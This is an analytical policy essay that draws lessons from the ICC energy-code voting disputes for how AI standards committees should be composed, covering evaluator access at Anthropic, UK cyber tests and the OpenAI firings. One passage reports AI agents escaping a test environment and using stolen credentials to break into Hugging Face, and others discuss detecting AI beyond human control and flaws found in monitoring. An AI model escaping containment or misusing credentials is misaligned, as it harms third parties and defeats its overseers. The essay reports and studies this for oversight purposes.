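If a committee rejected a proposal, the majority that officials needed to pass it in the final vote rose to two-thirds, as with the ICC's other codes. The builders and two allies could therefore block a rule that most officials wanted.

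NAHB's chairman at the time, Greg Ugalde, said the members it nominated made up their own minds and didn't vote as a bloc. He called the idea of a secret pact "ludicrous" and said the association had never hidden its opposition to requirements that cost more than they were worth. The ICC at first denied to the Times that it had an agreement, but ICC vice president Michael Pfeiffer later told Fine Homebuilding that everyone involved in the codes knew about it. The ICC also pointed out that its board reviewed NAHB's nominees like any others, that industry never had a majority, and that officials cast the final vote.

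The point about the final vote is the strongest, though it omits the higher threshold. Pfeiffer defended the threshold as a way to give weight to the committee's expertise. That makes sense if the committee's judgement is mainly technical, but less sense if a third of its voters come from the industry that has to pay.

A record of how the four members voted would test Ugalde's claim. NAHB's newsletters suggest that the committees usually agreed with it. In 2015 NAHB reported agreement on 81% of 259 proposals, and said that only 6% of the proposals it opposed had come through the hearings intact. It later said it had blocked requirements for triple-glazed windows in colder regions, more efficient water heaters and houses ready for solar panels. Some of those proposals may have deserved to fail, so the figures can't show how many failed because of the reserved seats.

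The energy code improved much less after the agreement began to apply to it, which looks bad for the builders. According to the Federal Register (2024), the 2012 edition, which came out just as that happened, cut household energy costs by 23.9% compared with the previous edition. The 2015 edition improved efficiency by 0.87%, and the 2018 edition cut costs by 1.97%. Ballo has no doubt that the agreement slowed progress.

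Another explanation is that the 2012 edition had already achieved the easy savings by requiring more insulation and a test for air leaks. Builders and officials may both have wanted a pause after such a big change. But the next edition showed that plenty of savings were still available.

### The 2019 vote

Buildings produced nearly three-quarters of Minneapolis's emissions, and Kim Havey, the city's sustainability director, wanted stricter rules for new ones. The state controlled the rules for large buildings and used the ICC's code. Havey then learned that he could register to vote on that code.

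The Energy-Efficient Codes Coalition (EECC) and the US Conference of Mayors were giving the same message to officials in housing, health, fire, utilities and sustainability departments across the country. Fort Collins, Colorado, had 30 voters after the ICC rejected four others. "Nobody knew until 2018 or 2019 that there was this process," John Phelan, who managed energy services there, told HuffPost.

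NAHB says the campaign increased the number of eligible voters by 60%. The figure seems to come from the International Code Council's *Report on the Code Development Process* (2020), which counts 8,261 eligible voters and more than 3,100 applications during 2019. An increase of 3,100 to reach 8,261 is a 60% rise. This calculation treats every applicant as new, successful and recruited by the coalition, so it probably overstates the campaign's effect. The campaign was clearly large, though, and many applications came late, with 696 in the last ten days, including 186 on the final day.

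Turnout also rose sharply. IIBEC's *Online Governmental Consensus Vote Sees Significant Increase in Participation* (2017) reports that officials cast about 162,000 votes on 577 proposals in the equivalent vote in 2016, which is about 281 per proposal. In 2019 the average was 622.

Members had rejected 20 energy proposals twice, once in committee and again at the public hearing in October. The online vote ran from 19 November to 6 December, and all 20 won the two-thirds majority they needed. No proposal rejected at both stages had won an online vote since online voting began in 2014.

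EECC had sent voters a guide to 108 proposals, with the most important ones highlighted for voters with little time. In its summary of the appeals, NAHB points out that those 108 received the most votes. Twenty-three of them had lost twice, and six had received at most one vote in committee.

HuffPost reports that the new measures won by about three to one. At average turnout, that would be roughly 467 votes to 155, and a proposal with that result would have failed if about 160 of its supporters hadn't voted. For the actual proposals, that number was probably higher, because they drew more votes than average. Recruiting a few hundred officials could therefore have decided the result.

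### NAHB's appeal and what the reviewers found

NAHB asked the ICC to cancel the 20 results. In its *Written Submission of National Association of Home Builders In Support of Appeal*, NAHB argued that the definition of a voting member was far too broad. It said almost any government department deals with public health, safety or welfare, which meant that a police officer, for example, could vote on insulation.

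NAHB's best example was Boston, which had registered seven bodies, including the city council, the public works department and the water and sewer commission. Under the ICC's current allocation, a city of Boston's size gets 12 votes for each body, or 84 in all. A mayor who liked the proposals could presumably encourage every department to use its votes. NAHB also argued that having to travel to the hearings had once kept out people who didn't care about the code, while an online voter could follow a guide and finish in about an hour.

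The worry about expertise had some basis. Anne Anderson, an engineer and NAHB member who sat on the appeals board, told HuffPost that voters approved a proposal on battery storage in homes with solar panels even after its author found a mistake in the wording and asked people to vote against it. But the recruits also included city energy staff, who may understand an energy code better than many building inspectors do.

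NAHB had also been happy with broad participation before it lost. In 2016 the chairman of its codes committee called low turnout "a real problem". In 2018 Craig Drumheller, who later wrote the appeal, called for more voting and praised NAHB's voter guides.

Drumheller was also one of the five members of the committee that checked the 2019 result. The committee unanimously confirmed that the vote was valid. It also told the ICC's board, by three votes to two, that the energy results closely matched one voting guide, though it hadn't examined any others. NAHB (2020) itself agreed that the ICC had followed its existing procedures.

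The International Code Council (ICC) appeals board reached the same conclusion in September 2020. Its *Appeals Board Report on the Impact of Online Voting* (2020) found "no clear evidence of a violation" and recommended rejecting the appeal, and the ICC's board of directors agreed. NAHB had a reasonable complaint about the rules, but the coalition had only used them more effectively than the builders had.

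### The provisions the board removed anyway

The ICC's board still removed four measures from the 2021 edition. One would have required wiring next to gas appliances, so that the owner could later replace them with electric ones, and another would have required equipment for charging electric cars.

The appeals board found both outside the purpose of the code, which was "the effective use and conservation of energy over the useful life of each building" (International Code Council's *Appeals Board Report on Scope and Intent*, 2020). This reading is defensible, because a spare socket saves no energy by itself, but it is debatable, because the socket makes it cheaper to install a more efficient appliance later in the building's useful life.

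The other two measures set efficiency requirements for gas water heaters and banned continuously burning pilot lights. Opponents appealed, arguing that federal law already governed these products and overrode local rules. The directors followed the appeals board's advice and rejected the appeals, but then removed the measures. They explained in *Appeals on Committee Reconsideration and Preemption Concluded* (2020) that the codes shouldn't contain rules that federal law might invalidate.

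The environmental group NRDC argues in *At Long Last, a Truly Final 2021 Energy Code* that the directors overstepped, and should have checked only whether the ICC had followed its procedures, leaving questions of federal law to the lawyers of the governments that adopt the code. Even so, 17 of the 20 twice-defeated proposals survived, and the 2021 edition cut energy costs by 8.7%.

Companies were on both sides of the argument over electric wiring. Gas associations and house builders wanted the measures removed. The electrical manufacturers' association, NEMA, and the electric utilities' association wanted to keep them, as did architects and environmental groups. Gas companies stood to lose future customers, builders would have paid for the wiring, and NEMA's members could have sold it. Mueller and Yoo hope this kind of rivalry will keep an industry from acting as a bloc. Here it gave each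 side a well-funded advocate, but it did not guarantee that either would argue for future residents.

### The move to a balanced committee

The appeals board also suggested replacing the energy code with a standard, which a committee would write and approve without a final vote by officials. It said energy efficiency was so technical and changed so quickly that it needed longer debate. HuffPost reports that nobody had asked for the change in the appeals. Anderson said another board member had proposed it, and NAHB denied asking any member for it.

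The idea went to an ICC committee on long-term reform, where Drumheller moved to support it. The motion passed eight to six, with two abstentions.

More than 200 people and organisations sent comments to the ICC, and about three-quarters of them opposed the change. Ruppenthal reports in *DOE, House Energy committee question proposed building energy code changes* that the opponents included government bodies in 28 states. The US Department of Energy said it didn't see why the change was necessary. The American Institute of Architects and several members of Congress also objected, as did the ICC's own sustainability council, by six votes to one. According to HuffPost, builders sent just over half of the supportive comments.

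Supporters argued that a committee could spend months on a difficult proposal, while speakers at the hearings have only a few minutes and online voters may not listen to any of them. This is a good argument for more deliberation, but less drastic changes could have achieved it. Donald Mock, a code official in Maryland, wanted to keep the vote and limit it to people who use the code in their work. The appeals board itself had suggested requiring voters to give a reason for overturning a hearing's decision.

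The ICC's directors approved the change in March 2021. Government members would have a third of the seats on the new committee, and no interest could have more than a third. Ruppenthal notes in *Code council approves plan to limit city, state input despite pushback* that the board had streamed its January discussion to the public but not the March meeting. NAHB welcomed the decision.

The ICC had told Congress that it had never specifically analysed how its committees' membership affected the energy code. So it changed who voted on the code without having studied whether the previous voters had produced worse rules.

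### The 2024 edition

Two new committees wrote the 2024 edition, one for houses and small apartment buildings and one for commercial buildings. NAHB's *2024 International Energy Conservation Code* reports that NAHB's builders and staff sat on both.

Significant improvements to the energy code continued after the officials' vote ended, although Charles Eley of Architecture 2030, a group that campaigns for low-carbon buildings, had warned that they would stop. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Determination Regarding Energy Efficiency Improvements in the 2024 International Energy Conservation Code* (2024) estimates that homes built to the 2024 edition would use 7.8% less energy than those built to the 2021 edition and cost 6.6% less to run.

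The residential committee also put electric readiness back into the main text. Five appellants then filed nine appeals against parts of the two drafts. NEMA says the appeals board's four members unanimously recommended dismissing all nine. On 18 March 2024 the directors upheld the appeals in part, according to HPAC Engineering's *ICC Makes Final Decision on 2024 IECC Appeals, Challenges* (2024).

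Several of the energy code's requirements were moved to optional appendices, which apply only where a state or city adopts them. These requirements covered wiring for future electric appliances, preparation for solar panels and batteries, car charging, and controls that reduce a building's electricity use when the grid is under strain. Appendices for all-electric buildings went into a separate document with a warning about federal law.

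The directors reasoned that the main text could contain only measures that directly saved energy in buildings, while appendices could also deal with greenhouse gases. They had written this distinction into the code's statement of intent when they changed the procedure, so the appellants had a stronger case than in 2020.

NEMA called the decision "a stark example of how a select few can overturn the desire of many". It was not a neutral critic, since its members would have sold much of the equipment, but it said that both the committees and the appeals board had supported the measures.

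For electric readiness, control over the code's purpose mattered more than who voted on the wording. About 2,000 voters, nearly all of them public officials, took part in the 2019 vote that approved the measure. Under different rules, a balanced committee that included builders approved it for 2024. The same board removed it from the main text both times. All 18 directors are government officials, and other members elect them.

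### The 2027 edition and the split planned for 2030

The committee for homes finished its work on the 2027 edition in July 2026, and the International Code Council planned to publish the final draft on 1 December, according to the council's *Energy Conservation Consensus Committees*. Window + Door's *2027 Residential IECC Nears Completion* reports that three window and glass industry associations worked with an advocacy group on the new edition's stricter requirements for windows. Window makers can charge more for better windows, so this is another rule that would benefit the companies that sell the product and may also benefit residents.

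One participant in the committee process wrote in Walls & Ceilings that the work had averaged four hours a day, four days a week, and that code officials had played a bigger part in the old process. A trade association can pay someone to spend 16 hours a week on a code, but a small town's building department probably can't, so code officials may have less influence than one would expect from their third of the seats.

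The ICC will publish two energy codes for 2030. The main one will exclude car charging, energy storage, renewable power and readiness measures, according to New Buildings Institute's *The 2030 IECC*. The second, IECC Stretch, will include them for places that want to go further. The ICC says this gives governments a choice. A state that adopts only the main code will get none of these measures, even as an appendix.

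Gas companies had asked for a narrower code. The American Gas Association's *AGA Files Comments on 2027 IECC Draft Scope and Intent* argued that the code should concentrate on saving energy. The split moves in the direction the association wanted, but that doesn't show that its comments caused the split.

### Comparing the editions

The savings below are for homes, and each is measured against the previous edition of the code. The figures come from the Federal Register and the U.S. Department of Energy.

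| Edition | Who decided | What passed | Saving in energy costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Officials at the final hearing | Improvements that efficiency advocates had pressed for | 10.8% |
| 2012 | Officials at the final hearing | More insulation, air-leak tests, more efficient lighting | 23.9% |
| 2015 | Officials at the final hearing, after a committee with reserved NAHB seats | Few stricter requirements | 0.87% (energy use) |
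| 2018 | Officials online, after the same kind of committee | Better windows and lighting | 1.97% |
| 2021 | A much larger online electorate, after the same kind of committee | More insulation and 17 of the 20 twice-defeated proposals | 8.7% |
| 2024 | A balanced committee, then the board on appeal | Further savings, with electric readiness moved to an appendix | 6.6% |
| 2027 | A balanced committee | Stricter window requirements, among other changes | Too early to estimate |

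The best evidence comes from the 2019 cycle, when the same 20 proposals lost in October and won by early December. Technology and the politics of climate change couldn't have changed much in six weeks. Different people were voting, and they had different information, since many online voters hadn't heard the debate and some had EECC's guide. We can't separate the effects of the two. Online voting alone doesn't explain the reversal, because officials also voted online on the 2018 edition, which saved very little energy.

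The fall in savings after 2012 is weaker evidence against NAHB's reserved seats. It is consistent with the vote arithmetic on a committee with 11 votes, but it is a single change and followed the biggest improvement in the table. The change from 2021 to 2024 is even harder to interpret because cities had adopted climate targets, efficient equipment had improved, and the directors had rewritten the code's purpose to call for the most efficiency that was feasible and cost-effective. Any of these might have kept savings up even if the new committee was more cautious than the old electorate.

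The estimates are also based on builders following the model code, and many don't have to. By December 2023 only five states had energy rules for homes as strict as the 2021 edition. Another 23 still had rules at the level of the 2009 edition, including Ohio, which had adopted the 2018 edition and then weakened it. The ICC argues that agreement among builders and officials makes states more willing to adopt a code. It may be right, but the 2015 and 2018 editions required little more of builders than the 2012 edition, and many states still didn't adopt them in full.

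A larger saving doesn't necessarily mean a better rule. The federal housing department, HUD, estimates that the 2021 edition saves a household $963 a year and $15,000 over the life of the home, after costs. But for most states HUD compared it with the 2009 edition. Much of that benefit therefore comes from the 2012 improvements, and the estimate is weak evidence about the proposals that passed in 2019.

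Anderson gave HuffPost an example of a requirement she thought wasteful: insulation that costs $1,000 and saves $42 a year in a warm state such as Georgia or Florida. She said it would take 100 years to pay for itself, but on her figures it would take about 24. Her objection could be right for a buyer who borrows the money, because a 30-year loan of $1,000 at 5% interest costs about $65 a year, $23 more than the insulation saves. But the insulation may outlast the loan, and this calculation leaves out the pollution that the insulation prevents.

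## Whether outsiders can match the companies' knowledge of AI

The main argument for giving AI companies a vote on AI standards is that the standards often depend on facts outsiders can't look up. For a building code, by contrast, anyone can look up what insulation costs in Georgia and work out how much heat it saves. If AI companies don't get a vote, someone else must know enough to notice when a company's draft is too weak.

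The companies' lead is much larger for some kinds of knowledge than for others:

| Kind of knowledge | Who holds it | How outsiders can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | The developer | Confidential access |
| Results of internal tests | The developer and any evaluators it lets in | Confidential access, or repeating the test on a released model |
| Incidents | Developers, users and victims | Public databases, victims' reports and investigations |
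| Records of everyday use | Developers, cloud providers and business customers | Data-sharing agreements or legal powers |
| Skill in testing models | Companies, government institutes, non-profits and universities | Hiring and practice |

People can write many standards with little knowledge of training methods. For example, a committee doesn't need to know how a developer trained a hiring system to write a test for whether it wrongly rejects too many women. But the committee would need to know far more to decide how much research a company may hand over to AI before the company must take extra precautions.

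Outsiders can repeat many internal tests once a company releases a model, much as federal scientists could burn two upholstered chairs without the chemical companies' help. But they can't test a model the company keeps to itself, and they usually can't test a released model with its safeguards switched off.

Firefighters attend house fires and can record what happened, but nobody has that job for AI. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, and identified 12 kinds of evidence. Outsiders can collect some of it without the companies' help. For example, the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of incidents from conversations with AI systems that people shared publicly. This method finds only what users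 notice and choose to post. Bollinger and colleagues accept that many of the most revealing traces are in companies' private logs.

Companies other than the developers also have records of everyday use. A small number of cloud providers run most large models, so they can see some of the traffic when an AI agent calls on one. A lender knows which applicants it refused and which borrowers failed to repay, while the company that supplied its scoring system may know neither. A regulator could ask the lender directly for this information.

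Giving a company a vote doesn't oblige it to share what it knows. Its employee can attend every meeting without mentioning a bad test result, just as Arconic kept its failed fire tests from the body that certified its panels. The offer of a vote also hasn't brought in all the best-informed companies. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and several other leading developers were largely absent from the committees.

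### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic also supplied figures on training and computing power, forecasts for a future model, and test scores for models it hadn't released.

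METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this estimate and wouldn't have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many test scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who saw only the released models could have attributed this to a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The internal scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. Even Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed AI safety researcher outside the companies, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which is at or below the bottom of METR's range.

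The index isn't conclusive, though. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, which a committee with only the public risk report could not have done. In that report, from August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's best estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's private indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's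 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of METR's work on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

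Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it would apply even more strongly to a standards committee, where rival developers would read whatever the company submitted. The committee could have METR's conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. That may be enough to decide whether companies should have to measure how much AI speeds up their research, but it isn't enough to decide how much of a speedup should trigger extra safeguards. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and committee members would have no way to choose between them.

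Staffing was not the main obstacle. The study took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, so a team of about six could study each of five developers this way twice a year. The team would still need the companies to give it access.

### What evaluators give up for access

Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

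METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. But an evaluator that needs access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that grants it. In its report on an earlier pilot with AI companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that working relationships had affected which redactions it challenged. It had also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. And it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a standards committee would want when choosing between two companies' safety practices.

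METR's dependence on access hasn't stopped it from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the sample size, questions and framing of a survey on model use.

Sharing confidential data also gives attackers another place to steal it from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

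These arrangements are voluntary, although Anthropic and other companies have promised the White House to work with outside evaluators or auditors. A legal power to demand evidence would be harder to withdraw. Mowshowitz backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would give elected officials the evidence without giving the company a vote.

### What a public institute could measure

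Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced models itself. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, it examined whether three OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had gone through a security review, and its designers hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to find their own.

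*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. In a blog post on the tests, the institute said that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. It also disclosed that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

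The institute needed people who could build a realistic network. It also needed versions of the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which presumably only OpenAI could provide. It didn't need to know how OpenAI had trained the models. Staff who can build such a network could tell a committee that a company's proposed security test was too easy and design a harder one.

The results don't show how well OpenAI's safeguards work in public use, so a standard would have to test those separately. Timing is also a problem. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress had surprised the institute. Its testers can measure the model they are given, but they may not know what a company will have in six months. Standards committees work slowly, so one that included this test in a standard might not publish it until long after every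 leading model could easily get through the network.

Other public bodies can draw on some of this skill. METR works with the AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which has staff observing JTC 21. This is a useful check on the companies, but it also means several regulators may rely on the same small group of experts and repeat the same mistakes.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

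Outside evaluators also need company employees who will explain things to them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

Several weeks later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the firings on 2 October. A week later OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

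The fired researchers disagree with OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the three wrote in a letter that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

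The Wall Street Journal later reported that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), which summarises the Journal's report, OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

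OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it says the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Both could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. The three fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whichever account is right, anyone at OpenAI who speaks to METR now has a reason to be more careful. Employees who sit on a standards committee also have to follow their employer's confidentiality rules, so giving OpenAI a vote on one would not free its staff to say what they know.

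Written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator, and through which channels, would protect both sides. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and these contracts could include such rules. Contracts also need to last long enough for assessors to check that the problems they report have been fixed. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system for three weeks, and METR reported vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR had not checked this.

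### Who supplies evidence in public comments

Companies might keep their best evidence private and still supply more published evidence than anyone else. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments sent to American federal agencies in response to 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI. They kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, near-copies from mass campaigns and unreadable files.

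A language model then extracted the sources that each comment cited. The researchers compared its output with 4,813 passages they had labelled by hand and found that about four in five of the extracted citations were correct. They also adjusted for length, since long comments cite more. Their estimates imply the following for a comment of typical length:

| Commenter | Sources cited | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
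|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | No clear difference |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |

Businesses cited websites far more than any other kind of source. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. If so, counting only the businesses' own comments would understate what industry as a whole supplies.

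Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight organisations made 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups, compared with ten businesses. Of the research works that universities cited, 40% were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. This is inconsistent with the researchers' statement, in their discussion, that businesses refer to their own research most often. Preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, made up 64% of businesses' citations of their own research, compared with 39% for universities.

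The researchers find little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with information. They call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning people who widen the choices open to a policymaker, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow them. The data don't fully support these labels. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine how commenters used their sources, and a campaign group can cite fifty papers that all support its own position.

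Citations are also a poor measure of knowledge. A developer that describes an unpublished test of its own model has nothing to cite, and a company can share important information in a private meeting. The study is good evidence that agencies can get published research from people outside the industry, but it doesn't show how much of what Anthropic redacted is available elsewhere.

### Who could play the insurers and the fire service

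Different groups hold evidence about buildings, and many of them want different things. Plastic conduit makers had every reason to challenge what steel producers told the NFPA. Insurers know what they have paid out, fire services see which buildings burn, and laboratories can set fire to a wall and publish the result. AI has rough equivalents, most of which have something to sell:

| Holder of evidence about buildings | Nearest equivalent in AI | What it could gain from a standard |
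|---|---|---|
| Makers of rival materials | Competing developers | An advantage over rivals |
| Insurers | Insurers that cover AI failures | Customers, if the standard requires insurance |
| Fire services | Government institutes and cyber security agencies | Larger budgets, but no sales |
| Testing laboratories | Evaluators and auditors | Fees, if the standard requires outside assessment |
| Alarm and sprinkler companies | Security vendors | Sales of monitoring and protection tools |

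Competing developers can test each other's released models and publicise the faults they find, but they can't see each other's internal results. They also have little reason to expose a weakness that all their models share. Insurers would have a strong interest in accurate evidence, but only about harms they have to pay for. If a lender wrongly refuses a thousand borrowers because of a faulty scoring system and none of them sues, its insurer may never hear about it.

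Government institutes are the closest equivalent to the fire service because they have nothing to sell and can pass on what they learn to people at risk. Constantin reports that after the December tests, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. But unlike a fire crew, which can enter a burning house without the builder's permission, the AI Security Institute needs a developer's cooperation to test a model without its safeguards.

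Evaluators are harder to classify. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio and with Accenture, a large consultancy. Accenture could win business from a standard that made outside assessment compulsory, so its position is much like that of a sprinkler company in 2008. METR doesn't charge Anthropic, but such a standard would give it more access and influence. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It is debatable whether a group that can work only with the company's data, on the company's premises, is fully independent operationally.

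Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. AI evaluations differ most from fire tests in how easily others can repeat them. A second laboratory can build the same wall and burn it again, which could have revealed the effect of Celotex's extra boards. Nobody can repeat METR's assessment without Anthropic's records.

Hugging Face could be in several of these positions at once. It was the victim of the July break-in, so it has evidence that didn't come from OpenAI. Its business is hosting AI models, and it is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. A committee would have to decide whether to count it as an affected party, a regulated firm or a seller of assessments.

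Cloud providers have a similar conflict. Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable way to find an AI agent that has escaped control is to look at traffic to the few companies that run large models. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the largest cloud providers, also develop AI and would have to comply with many of the standards. Bollinger and colleagues therefore want an independent international monitor, and they think long-term funding from outside the industry would help it more than any other structural change. With that funding, the monitor could criticise AI companies more freely, but it would still need their agreement, or a legal power, to see their logs.

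## Which building code rules would suit AI standards

An AI standards body could copy rules that code bodies already use, such as caps on how many seats one interest group can hold. It could also adopt rules that might have prevented a known failure, such as the misleading fire tests of Grenfell's insulation. Comparing how one proposal fares under several voting systems shows what some of these rules would change.

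Suppose a committee of 11 must decide whether developers have to give outside evaluators access to a model before release. Four members work for developers, two for evaluators and two for regulators. An insurer, a company that buys AI systems and a consumer group have one member each. Everyone votes, and the four developer members oppose the rule.

### Who could block the access rule

| Voting rule | Votes to approve | Votes to block | What developers need to block it |
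|---|---|---|---|
| Four developer seats, simple majority | 6 of 11 | 6 | Two allies |
| Four developer seats, two-thirds | 8 of 11 | 4 | No allies |
| Three developer seats, two-thirds | 8 of 11 | 4 | One ally |
| Three developer seats, simple majority | 6 of 11 | 6 | Three allies |
| Final vote by 60 officials, committee in favour | 31 of 60 | 30 | 30 officials |
| Final vote by 60 officials, committee against | 40 of 60 | 21 | Two allies on the committee, then 21 officials |

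The last two rows follow the ICC's system, with four developers on a committee that decides by simple majority.

The two-thirds rule, which is meant to ensure broad support, gives the developers a veto here because they hold four of the 11 seats, slightly more than a third. Taking away one of their seats removes the veto. The evaluators and regulators also have four votes between them, so they could block a weak version that gave evaluators only a day with the model. Their veto is less useful, though, because developers can carry on without a rule if nothing passes.

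The evaluators also have a stake, since the rule would bring them work. If only the evaluators had to withdraw, nine members would remain. Under a simple majority, the developers could then block the rule with one ally instead of two. A body that disqualifies the firms that would profit from a rule should also disqualify the firms that would pay for it.

The developers might not vote together. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* compares two proposals for federal oversight. OpenAI's, published in June 2026, doesn't let the evaluator stop a release. Anthropic proposed eight days later that the government be able to block or reverse a release that fails its tests. If one of the four developers voted for access, the other three would need an ally even under the two-thirds rule. A committee shouldn't depend on such a split, because a company can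 change its position when its interests change.

### Letting developers testify without voting

Developers could propose wording, submit evidence and answer questions, but not vote. This would stop a company from voting down a rule because of its cost. The seven other members of the example committee could then approve the access rule with four votes, or five if a two-thirds majority were required.

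House builders lost several fights over the 2027 codes, which is fairly good evidence that such a system can pass rules an industry opposes. There is much less evidence that it produces better rules. The ICC only partly separates the two roles, because companies have votes on the committees that can raise the officials' threshold to two-thirds. An AI body could deny its committees that power. In the example, developers who won over two committee members would then need 30 officials to block the rule, instead of 21.

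Companies might share less if they had no vote. The federal agency NIST is drafting AI standards in a project that lets companies comment but not vote, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, still sent recommendations on an early outline. This is weak evidence that companies would contribute without a vote, because industry will be able to vote when the draft reaches a formal committee.

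Confidential information is harder to get. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), which came out of CSET workshops on other industries' standards, reports that trade associations can give OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, a shared opinion without naming the companies behind it. This encourages firms to pass on information that might otherwise expose them to lawsuits. Anonymity works when an association has hundreds of members, but if only four or five companies could have run a particular experiment, their rivals could probably guess which one did.

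### Counting seats by who pays

A cap of three developer seats fails if the fourth seat goes to someone who depends on a developer, such as a university researcher whose laboratory a developer funds through a grant. In the example, if the researcher votes with the three developers, the developers regain their veto, although the official list shows only three developers.

An AI standards body would need to ask where each member's money comes from. It might count members as developers if they get more than a tenth of their income or research budget from an AI developer. Code bodies already collect some of this information. The International Code Council's *ICC Committee Application* requires committee members to report any change in their employer, their source of funding or the organisation they represent. The NFPA also classifies members by who funds them, though it may still count a consulting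 engineer as a user.

The arithmetic behind a cap is certain, but its effect on real standards is uncertain because nobody has compared similar committees with and without one. The energy code improved little while house builders had four of 11 votes, but other factors could explain that. There is even less evidence for counting members by who funds them. The best argument for it is the dispute over JTC 21, where two counts of industry's share may have disagreed mainly because they treated consultants differently.

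### Publishing clients and travel money

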